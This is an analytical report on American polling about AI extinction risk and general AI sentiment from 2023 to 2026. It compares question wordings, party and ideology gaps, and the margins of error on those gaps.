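# Party and Country Differences in Public Concern about AI Catastrophe

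## What polls on AI danger ask, and how groups are compared

Pollsters began asking the public about extinction from artificial intelligence in earnest in the spring of 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. That April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Many more polls have followed, but most are about how people feel about AI in general, and only a few are about the danger itself. Commentators cite both kinds when they argue over whether fear of AI is becoming a partisan issue in the United States and whether it is mainly a Western or English-speaking fear.

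AI catastrophe covers human extinction, lesser threats to human survival, and AI escaping human control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to win public support for regulating AI, similarly lists "catastrophic damage, loss of control, and human extinction". A catastrophe question is a survey question about any of these. A general sentiment question is about AI as a whole or AI products, such as whether they make people excited or nervous, or whether AI will be good for the country.

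Groups that worry more about AI ending humanity can also be more positive about AI in general, so a figure for one attitude should not be read as a figure for the other. In a second YouGov poll from April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States, compared with 54% of non-users. The surveys were three years apart, so part of the contrast may be due to a change in who uses AI.

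### Five kinds of question

Published figures for American concern range from 6% to 73%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what pollsters asked. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They also distinguish between what people think, what they feel and how they act. An estimate of the odds of extinction is a thought, worry is a feeling, and the issues people vote on are closer to action.

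YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, measured both general sentiment about AI and worry about extinction. One question was "Do you think that the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be", with answers from very positive to very negative, and 46% chose a negative one. The last question in the published results was how concerned people were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. The totals are nearly equal, but the breakdown by race suggests that the two questions measure different attitudes. Among white respondents, 48% expected a negative effect on society and 43% worried about extinction, while among Black respondents (only about 140 people) the figures were 30% and 45%.

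Polls also measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is well below the 45% who told YouGov two months earlier that they were concerned. The two figures are compatible because people can worry about something without thinking it likely.

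Pollsters also ask people to choose among causes of extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) gave 1,128 citizens a list and asked them to pick up to three causes as "the most likely to cause human extinction". Only 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. The question ranks causes, so the 16% leaves out anyone who gives AI a real chance of ending humanity but puts three other causes above it. It may also include people who think extinction is almost impossible but find AI the least implausible option.

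Ranking can even reverse a party gap, which is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, in percentage points. On the list question 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI, a gap of minus 6. On YouGov's worry question the following spring the gap was plus 4. Nothing need have changed in between. Democrats had spent many of their three picks elsewhere: 56% of them chose climate change, against 12% of Republicans, and 35% chose a pandemic, against 19%. (Both gaps are also small enough for chance to account for them.)

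Asking without a list of risks shows who thinks of AI unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, asks people to name three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". In an earlier round, with 300 participants from the paid-survey website Prolific, 24% of American participants named AI. In the 2026 update, 34% did. Because respondents had to think of AI themselves, these figures are closer to a measure of awareness than of worry.

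Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. The standard measure is an open question that Gallup (2026) asks every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The Argument used a variant that asked voters for their top two issues, and Jain reports that 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI, which leaves roughly 2% who thought it likely and did. So about one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than among all voters, which suggests that expecting extinction does very little to make AI a voting issue.

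Even two polls that both ask about worry can get very different results. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points above YouGov's figure from April. Part of the difference comes from the answer options. In the YouGov poll, 18% were not sure, while about 2% gave no opinion in the Quinnipiac poll. Among people who took a side, the shares are about 54% and 74%, a difference of 20 points. The rest could come from Quinnipiac's softer wording ("could potentially threaten" rather than "will cause the end") or from six months of news, which included warnings about rogue AI agents. The two polls alone can't show how much each factor contributed, so they are not evidence that public fear rose by 28 points.

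### What "concerned about the possibility" means

The most common catastrophe question, "How concerned are you about the possibility" that AI ends humanity, is ambiguous. It can mean how much the possibility troubles you, given how likely you think it is, or how bad it would be if it happened. A respondent who puts the odds at one in a million may answer "very concerned" because the end of humanity would be terrible, while another who puts them at one in five may answer "not very concerned" because they think worrying will not help.

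The second YouGov poll of April 2023 asked 1,000 citizens about both the likelihood of nine possible causes of human extinction and their concern about each. People appear to base concern partly on how likely an outcome is and partly on how bad it would be, in proportions that can't be determined from the answers. The rankings for likelihood and concern differed. An act of God came third for likelihood, at 62%, but only 42% were concerned about it, while the figures for AI were 44% and 46%. Severity alone can't explain concern either, because all nine causes end in extinction and should then have scored about the same, yet concern ranged from 25% for an alien invasion to 66% for nuclear weapons. People who called an event impossible weren't asked about concern, which lowers the figures for the more fanciful causes, though probably not by enough to explain the whole range.

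Other results also suggest that respondents take the question loosely. Before any cause came up in that poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The general figure should be at least as high as the specific one, and YouGov attributed the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than the general claim that contains it. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, only a few points below the figure for AI.

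Groups are hard to compare because two groups might see the same odds of catastrophe but report different amounts of worry. In the 2023 poll, 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of those 65 and older, a difference of 17 points. The difference in concern about the end of humanity was 33 points, 62% compared with 29%. Something besides the estimated odds separated young from old, and the same could be true of Democrats and Republicans, or Americans and Japanese.

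The question does give steady results. YouGov reordered its April 2023 questionnaire after critics complained that earlier items had primed people to fear AI, and the share concerned stayed at 46%. An ambiguous question can still track change over the years if people keep reading it the same way.

### Panels and party labels

Most of these polls use panels, standing pools of people who answer surveys online or by phone. A probability-based panel recruits people by random selection from the whole population, and nobody can volunteer for it. AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, ran its July survey on one such panel, AmeriSpeak. About 25% of the households selected joined the panel, and about 30% of the members invited to the survey completed it, for an overall response rate of 7.4%.

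An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. YouGov selects a sample of its volunteers to resemble the country's adult citizens, then weights the answers so that people from under-represented groups count for more. The weights account for age, gender, race, education, region, past vote and party, among other things.

Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses. An opt-in poll will overstate worry about extinction if its volunteers use AI more than other people of the same age and party, and if frequent users still worry more, as they did in 2023. The gap between parties is more reliable than the overall level, because an error that raises both parties' figures equally doesn't change the difference between them.

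Party comparisons also depend on how pollsters classify independents. The May 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which called random phone numbers instead of using a panel, asked: "Generally speaking, do you consider yourself a Republican, a Democrat, an Independent, or what?" Many Americans answer "independent" but vote for the same party every time, so some pollsters add a follow-up question. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026), for example, asks whether people "typically lean more towards Democrats or more towards Republicans". Independents who then name a party are called leaners.

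The Annenberg Public Policy Center counts people who lean toward a party as members of that party, which leaves 157 of its 1,320 respondents as independents. YouGov counts leaners as independents, who made up 428 of its 1,099 respondents. YouGov's Democrats and Republicans are therefore a smaller and probably more committed group, so party gaps in the two surveys are not quite comparable.

### The margin of error on a party gap

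A margin of error measures how far a survey figure is likely to be from the true value because of chance in who was sampled. Pollsters usually set it so that 95 samples in 100 would give a figure within that distance of the true value. Strictly, it applies only to random samples, so it is a rough guide for opt-in panels, and it doesn't account for errors caused by bad wording.

Weighting widens a survey's margin of error because the results depend more heavily on the people whose answers count most. The design effect is the factor by which weighting raises the variance of an estimate above that of a simple random sample. The number of respondents divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026 had a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents gave about the same precision as an unweighted random sample of 790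 people. The margin of error for the whole sample was ±3.48 percentage points.

That figure, the one news reports usually print, is much too small for a party gap. Each party makes up less than half of the sample, so each party's percentage is shakier than the total. The gap then takes in the errors of both. With leaners included, the survey had 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. Dividing by 1.67 gives effective samples of 385 and 308. If p is the share giving an answer and n the effective sample, the margin on the gap is

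1.96 × √( p_D(1 − p_D)/n_D + p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R )

where D stands for Democrats and R for Republicans.

On the question about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact. The variance of the Democratic share is 0.41 × 0.59 / 385, or 0.00063, and the variance of the Republican share is 0.36 × 0.64 / 308, or 0.00075. They add up to 0.00138, whose square root is 0.037, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.073. The gap is thus 5 points, plus or minus about 7. The true gap could be anywhere from Republicans being 2 points more negative to Democrats being 12 points more negative, and it may well be zero.

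Eighty percent of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The same calculation gives this 22-point gap a margin of error of 6.8 points, or a range of about 15 to 29 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

The calculation is approximate because it applies the overall design effect to each party. AP-NORC publishes a separate margin of error for each party, 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a margin of about 8 points for the gap between the parties. In the YouGov poll, with 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, the margin for the gap is close to 10 points.

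Polarization means a party gap that widens over time, not a gap at one moment. If both parties grow more worried at the same pace, polarization does not increase. Detecting it requires at least two polls, and therefore four party percentages, each with its own error. For two independent polls of the Annenberg size, the margin of error on the change in the gap is √(7.3² + 7.3²), or about 10 points. A rise in the measured gap from 5 to 17 points is therefore very probably real, but a rise from 5 to 12 may be only sampling error. For two polls with party groups as small as YouGov's, the margin is nearly 14 points.

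Pollsters can detect changes smaller than these thresholds by interviewing the same people twice, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center mostly did in 2026, or by averaging many polls. Averaging four polls at each end of a period halves the margin of error on the change.

Some reported changes are large enough to pass anyway. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above, a change of 20 points that came almost entirely from liberals. These groups are defined by ideology, which overlaps with party but isn't the same, since plenty of Democrats call themselves moderate.

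## American polls on extinction and human survival, by party

YouGov has asked Americans the same question about extinction since April 2023, and the national results had barely changed by spring 2026. In the first poll, YouGov (2023) found that 19% of adults were very concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" and 27% were somewhat concerned. In spring 2026, the shares were 18% and 27%.

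In between, concern fell and then recovered. The total had slipped from 46% to 43% by November 20, 2023, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults. It was 36% about a year later, in a survey of 1,110 adults covered in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and 37% in March 2025. It then rose to 43% that June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in spring 2026. The 7-point fall between November 2023 and late 2024 is larger than sampling error would usually produce in polls of this size, while the 6-point rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds that range.

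Fewer people worried about extinction in 2024 even though AI models improved a great deal that year, which is evidence against the idea that the public simply grows more afraid as AI gets better. The open letter of spring 2023 and the news coverage around it may have raised concern for a while, though the series alone can't confirm that. Concern about extinction also didn't just follow the general mood. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% to 40%, while concern about extinction rose by one percentage point.

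The share of people who were most worried has been fairly steady, at 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in 2026. The share who were not at all concerned changed more, rising from 17% to 23% during 2023, but was back down to 16% in 2026.

YouGov (2026) also published the spring 2026 answers by party: 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is well within its margin of error of nearly 10 points. Almost the same share of each party was *not* concerned (36% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans), but more Republicans were unsure (17%, compared with 12% of Democrats). Among people who gave a definite answer, 59% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans and 49% of independents were concerned.

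### Democrats and Republicans from 2023 to 2026

Early figures by party come from a poll of registered voters that YouGov ran in the summer of 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors stricter regulation of AI. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In a poll like this, a three-point gap is indistinguishable from zero.

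These shares are about 30 points higher than those for YouGov's own question that year, mainly because the statement is easy to accept. People can believe that AI *could someday* pose a threat without thinking it likely or worrying about it. In the same poll, only 62% of voters were concerned at all about the growth of AI, so some evidently accepted that AI could threaten human existence but weren't concerned about its growth.

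By April 2025, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see AI as a threat to humanity. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI will threaten the future of humanity. Tech Brew (2025) describes the survey, by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, as a YouGov poll. The researchers took the 7-point gap as a sign that the parties were "relatively consistent", which is fair, since a gap that size could easily be sampling error in a poll of about a thousand people.

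"Will" is a stronger word than "could", but a threat to "the future of humanity" can be much milder than extinction. Someone who expects AI to ruin education or spread lies widely might well agree. The national figure in this poll was 56%. A month earlier, 37% had told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race.

The next poll, which YouGov ran between February 18 and March 1, 2026, asked 2,177 citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. If the parties made up their usual shares of the sample, the margin of error on that 9-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap is probably real. Some of it may reflect different feelings about technology in general. Democrats were also far more worried than Republicans about technology's effects on the environment (75% and 39%) and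 economic inequality (70% and 44%), while Republicans were more worried about its effect on moral values. A month later, when the question named AI, the gap was 4 points, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

In The Argument's poll of May and June 2026, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. The results by party are not public because the magazine limits the full breakdown to paying subscribers.

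The widest gap came in an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First carried out for Politico from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that, when asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. With about 700 people in each group and weighting like YouGov's, the margin of error on this gap would be around 6 points.

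But Landymore (2026) notes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the 17% who picked "almost certain" split evenly between Harris and Trump voters. The 10-point gap therefore comes almost entirely from people who saw a moderate or significant risk. The timing also matters because, a few days before the poll, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the leading AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea.

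| When | Respondents' view | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 (WIOD) | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| April 2025 (Eichen and colleagues) | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| February–March 2026 (YouGov) | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| March–April 2026 (YouGov) | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% | +4 |
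| September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | +10 |

Two other polls that month also found widespread worry but give only national figures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were *very* concerned, about twice the share in YouGov's spring survey.

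Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments. A party gap on such a question could come from disagreement about who will have AI as much as from disagreement about AI itself.

### Polls on building superintelligence

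Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than humans at nearly everything. Pollsters have started asking whether companies should be allowed to build it, and the answers depend heavily on which alternative the poll offers.

AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, found that 82% agreed with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Only 8% disagreed. But AIPI offered no opposing argument, and some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence.

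Later in the poll, respondents chose between a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's and an alternative policy. The ban would last until research had shown that such systems would be safe. Support for it depended heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation of AI systems at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was a set of mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures.

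The party gap also varied between questions answered by the same people on the same day. It was 1 point on the statement about control. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, the gap was 17 points, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing the ban. When the choice was between the ban and safety measures, the gap was 8 points, with 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans choosing the ban.

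In a newer poll, Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. Mousicos presents the survey as the firm's own, and a communications firm has some commercial interest in showing that AI companies have a trust problem, though probably less of a stake in the result than an advocacy group has. The 58% is a better guide than AIPI's 82% to how many voters oppose superintelligence outright, because people who would be happy to see it built once it was safe could also agree with AIPI's statement.

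In a Politico poll that gave a reason for each option, 48% of adults said AI was already good enough and development should be paused to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for the benefits. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by only 44% to 40%. Landymore concludes that Americans largely agree about the threat but disagree about what to do. The results only partly support this, since the gap between Harris and Trump voters was not much larger on the pause (14 points) than on the risk (10 points).

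### Whether Democrats have moved ahead

Going down the table, Democrats seem to start out about as concerned as Republicans and then become more concerned. The choice of pollster probably didn't create that pattern, because YouGov interviewed the respondents for the first four rows. Most of the comparison therefore draws on one panel, with similar volunteers each time.

Wording is a more serious problem, because no two rows use the same question. Within AIPI's June poll alone, the party gap ranged from 1 point to 17. Those questions were partly about regulation, on which the parties have long disagreed, so the range overstates how much a change of wording would affect a plain question about danger. Even so, the swing from minus 3 to plus 10 is only 13 points, smaller than the 16-point spread within that one poll. The 2023 question was also about whether AI could someday threaten human existence,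 while the later ones were mostly about worry or degree of risk. Democrats and Republicans might still be level on the 2023 question today, and repeating it word for word would be a better test than another new question.

Whether Democrats are ahead *now* is easier to answer. The four gaps since April 2025 average 7.5 points. Their margins of error are roughly 10, 7, 10 and 6 points, assuming party groups of ordinary size in the UMass and Politico polls. The margin on the average is

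√(10² + 7² + 10² + 6²) / 4 ≈ 4

which puts the Democratic lead somewhere between 3 and 12 points. The calculation treats Harris and Trump voters as Democrats and Republicans, and it leaves out the August 2025 ranking question, where the gap ran the other way. It also covers sampling error only. Still, four differently worded questions all pointing the same way is better evidence than any one of them.

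The best evidence of change over time comes from YouGov, which kept its question the same and found a 20-point swing that left liberals more concerned than conservatives. Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, not about catastrophe, but the answers shifted in the same direction. Republicans were about 15 points more concerned than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, and Tech Brew reports that the parties were level in 2025.

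It is unclear why the ideological gap was 17 points in September when the party gap was only 4 in the spring. Liberals may have become more worried over the summer, as warnings about AI agents multiplied, or ideology may simply divide people more sharply than party does on this issue. Comparing people by their 2024 vote doesn't show which explanation is right. In the spring YouGov poll, 52% of Harris voters and 47% of Trump voters were concerned, a gap of 5 points. The gap was twice as large in Politico's September poll, but that poll asked a different question, and the difference between the two gaps is within sampling error.

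Democrats have probably gone from being about as concerned as Republicans about AI causing human extinction to being modestly more concerned. The evidence for a shift is stronger for liberals than for Democrats as a whole. There is little sign that Republicans have become less worried. Conservatives were as concerned in 2026 as in 2023, nearly half of Republicans were concerned in the spring, and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk in September.

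One possible reason for the shift is the change of president. In YouGov's technology survey, 50% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. Democrats who distrust the people in charge of AI policy have an extra reason to expect a catastrophe. If this distrust explains much of the shift, the gap could close or reverse under a Democratic president.

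### High concern and low salience

None of this has made AI a major voting issue. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That doesn't necessarily mean they "don't care", as the poll's headline put it, because people can worry about many things at once. In the second YouGov poll of April 2023, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction, including an alien invasion. Those people made up about a fifth of everyone who was concerned about AI. To put AI in their top two issues, voters have to rank it above almost every other problem in the country.

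Extinction also worries people less than other possible results of AI. In the spring 2026 YouGov survey, 18% were very concerned about extinction. For the fifteen other results YouGov asked about, that share ranged from 37%, for the reinforcement of social biases, to 63%, for misleading deepfakes. Voters who name AI as a top issue may well be thinking of jobs or privacy, so the 6% who chose it in The Argument's poll can't all be counted as voting on catastrophe.

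Voters may also put off dealing with a risk that seems decades away. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, compared with 22% within fifty. It also estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI.

Some answers to poll questions about extinction are probably not firm beliefs. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% of Americans said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause. It's hard to believe that so many people were living as though that were true. People who have never thought about a question still pick an answer, and "somewhat likely" is an easy choice.

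Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that the equivalent event for AI would be a crisis.

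The argument that experience makes an issue salient works better for jobs than for extinction. Voters who see a neighbor lose a job to AI can change their minds before the next election, but nobody would be left to react to extinction. Under this argument, fear of extinction would have to come from a smaller event, such as an AI agent doing serious damage that people could plausibly see as a warning of worse to come. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, cautions that opinion on AI is still forming and that people haven't thought through what the policies they endorse would involve. Her caution applies to all such polling.

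In AIPI's June poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, including 75% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans, while 15% expected it to become less important. This is a prediction about politics in general, and the same people may not expect their own votes to change.

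## Repeated American surveys of general concern and regulation, by party

Pollsters have rarely repeated a question about AI catastrophe and published the answers by party, so most of the evidence on polarization comes from questions about general sentiment. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organization, has the longest series. It has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

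### Pew's series since 2021

Republicans were initially more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2021, and Tech Brew puts the Republican share about 15 points higher. By the summer of 2023, the shares had risen to 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. In June 2025 they were nearly equal, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. The figures for each party include people who lean toward it.

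Up to 2023, a period with ChatGPT's release in the middle, concern rose by roughly the same amount in both parties and the gap between them did not change. Over the next two years the gap narrowed by 14 points, mostly because the Republican figure fell by 9 points; the Democratic figure rose by 5. In YouGov's series on extinction, by contrast, the change came from liberals.

Sampling error can't account for a change that large. The 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points on the party gap. If the 2023 survey was of similar size, the margin on the change is 4 or 5 points. Question wording is a smaller concern. The 2021 question began with a description of computer programs that learn human tasks, which Pew later dropped, but the national figure moved by only one point in the next survey.

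By June 2025, the large gap between the parties in this series had disappeared, which is the opposite of polarization. The series doesn't show whether Democrats then stayed level with Republicans or kept moving in the same direction.

In late June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks this figure down by age but not by party. The party gap can't be inferred from the total, which moved by only 2 points between 2023 and 2025 while the gap moved by 14.

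Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% to 55% in a year, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 52% to 47%. Young adults lean Democratic, so Democrats may well have become more concerned than Republicans, but young independents and Republicans could also have produced the rise.

### The Annenberg panel in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center tracked opinion over a shorter period. It interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, including 1,241 (93%) of the first group.

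Comparing each person's two answers cut the margin of error from 4.8 points to 3.7 for the change in the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country. If the margin for a change in the party gap shrinks in the same proportion, it falls from about 10 points to 7 or 8.

The table gives the party gap and the gap by AI use. The gap by AI use is the share of people who had not used AI in the past month minus the share of heavy users, who had used it "many times" or almost every day.

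| Answer | Party gap, spring | Party gap, summer | Non-users minus heavy users, spring | Non-users minus heavy users, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | +7 | +5 | +12 | +25 |
| AI's impact on jobs will be negative | not asked | +16 | not asked | +1 |
| Worried about losing a job or hours to AI | +14 | not asked | −5 | not asked |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | +18 | +15 | +5 | +4 |
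| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +24 | +22 | +7 | +8 |

Democrats gave the more negative answer every time. The three party gaps that can be compared across the two waves each shrank by 2 or 3 points, well within the margin of error. The panel therefore makes a large widening between winter and midsummer unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one of about 5 points.

Data centers are the most informative case because opinion on them changed so quickly. Opposition to building one nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with increases of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. A large part of the public therefore turned against something related to AI without the parties moving further apart.

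The gap on AI's overall impact is also smaller than the gap on most of its particular effects. Across the two waves, the researchers asked about thirteen areas of life, and Democrats were more negative in all of them, with a median gap of 11 points. The gaps were widest on the environment (21 points), jobs (16) and the economy (15), where the parties disagreed long before AI. The gap on medical research was only 4 points. A pollster who asks about jobs will therefore find a much wider party gap than one who asks about AI as a whole, even with the same respondents in the same month.

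In the summer, the gap between non-users and heavy users of AI in their views of its overall impact was five times the party gap. Views on jobs, data centers and regulation differed a lot by party but little by AI use. People's experience with AI tools seems to shape whether they think the technology is good much more than what they want done about it.

The increase in the gap between users and non-users, from 12 points to 25, may overstate how much their opinions diverged. In the spring, 23% of non-users were unsure about AI's impact, compared with 15% in the summer. Among people who gave a view, the gap grew less, from about 24 points to 33. The researchers also reclassified people as users or non-users in each wave, and the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. Anyone who came to dislike AI and stopped using it would have joined the non-users and made that group more negative. With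 only 195 non-users in the spring and 253 in the summer, the margin of error on the change in the gap is around 14 points.

Nor does use explain the party gaps. In the summer 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users.

### Signs that Democrats are now more worried

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 63% of registered voters in a Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. The rise was 10 points among Democrats, 11 among independents and 13 among liberals. Balara does not list Republicans among the groups with notable increases, probably because their worry rose less. If each party made up about two-fifths of the voters, Republican worry can have risen by only 2 or 3 points, given the overall rise of 7.

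That is a relative shift of 7 or 8 points toward Democratic worry, in the same direction as Pew's. It is weak evidence on its own, because the poll had only 1,001 respondents and the margin of error on such a shift is at least 9 points. Balara also reports only changes, not levels. If Republicans were more worried to begin with, as they were in Pew's 2023 survey, the shift would have narrowed the gap.

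By the following spring, Democrats had a lower opinion of AI than Republicans did. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavorably and 53% of Republicans viewed it favorably. At most 47% of Republicans can have viewed it unfavorably, so the gap was at least 14 points. YouGov (2026) had found in February that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. But independents were the most negative group in the Fox poll, at 64% unfavorable, and it's hard to see how they could be following a party line.

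Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of companies that make AI. The Harris Poll scores the reputations of 100 well-known companies each year, and Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* compares the 2026 scores with those from 2024. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. These are points on a reputation scale, so they can't be compared with differences between percentages.

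Anthropic is the exception, with a partisan gap of 1 point. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, so if the parties were reacting to AI itself, both companies should show the divide. Earlier in the year, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The scores may therefore reflect opinions of a company's conduct and political allies more than fear of its products.

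When the Harris Poll asked about AI directly, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of it had become more positive in the past year. People are poor at remembering what they used to think, so these answers are better evidence of their current opinions than of any change. 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages. That 8-point gap is half the gap on jobs in general in the Annenberg panel.

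The widest party gaps appeared in two polls from late September 2026. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll taken from September 18 to 21. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, based on AP-NORC interviews with 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. The margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 6 points.

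Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, covered the AP-NORC poll for the Associated Press and wrote that worries about AI "cross party lines". That is accurate, since a majority of each party thought development was too fast. News reports tend to call a view bipartisan when most people in both parties hold it, so the parties can still differ by 22 points or more.

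| When | Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the US | 45% | 38% | +7 |
| April 2026 | Balara | Unfavorable view of AI | 61% | 47% at most | +14 at least |
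| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the US | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| September 18–21, 2026 | YouGov | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
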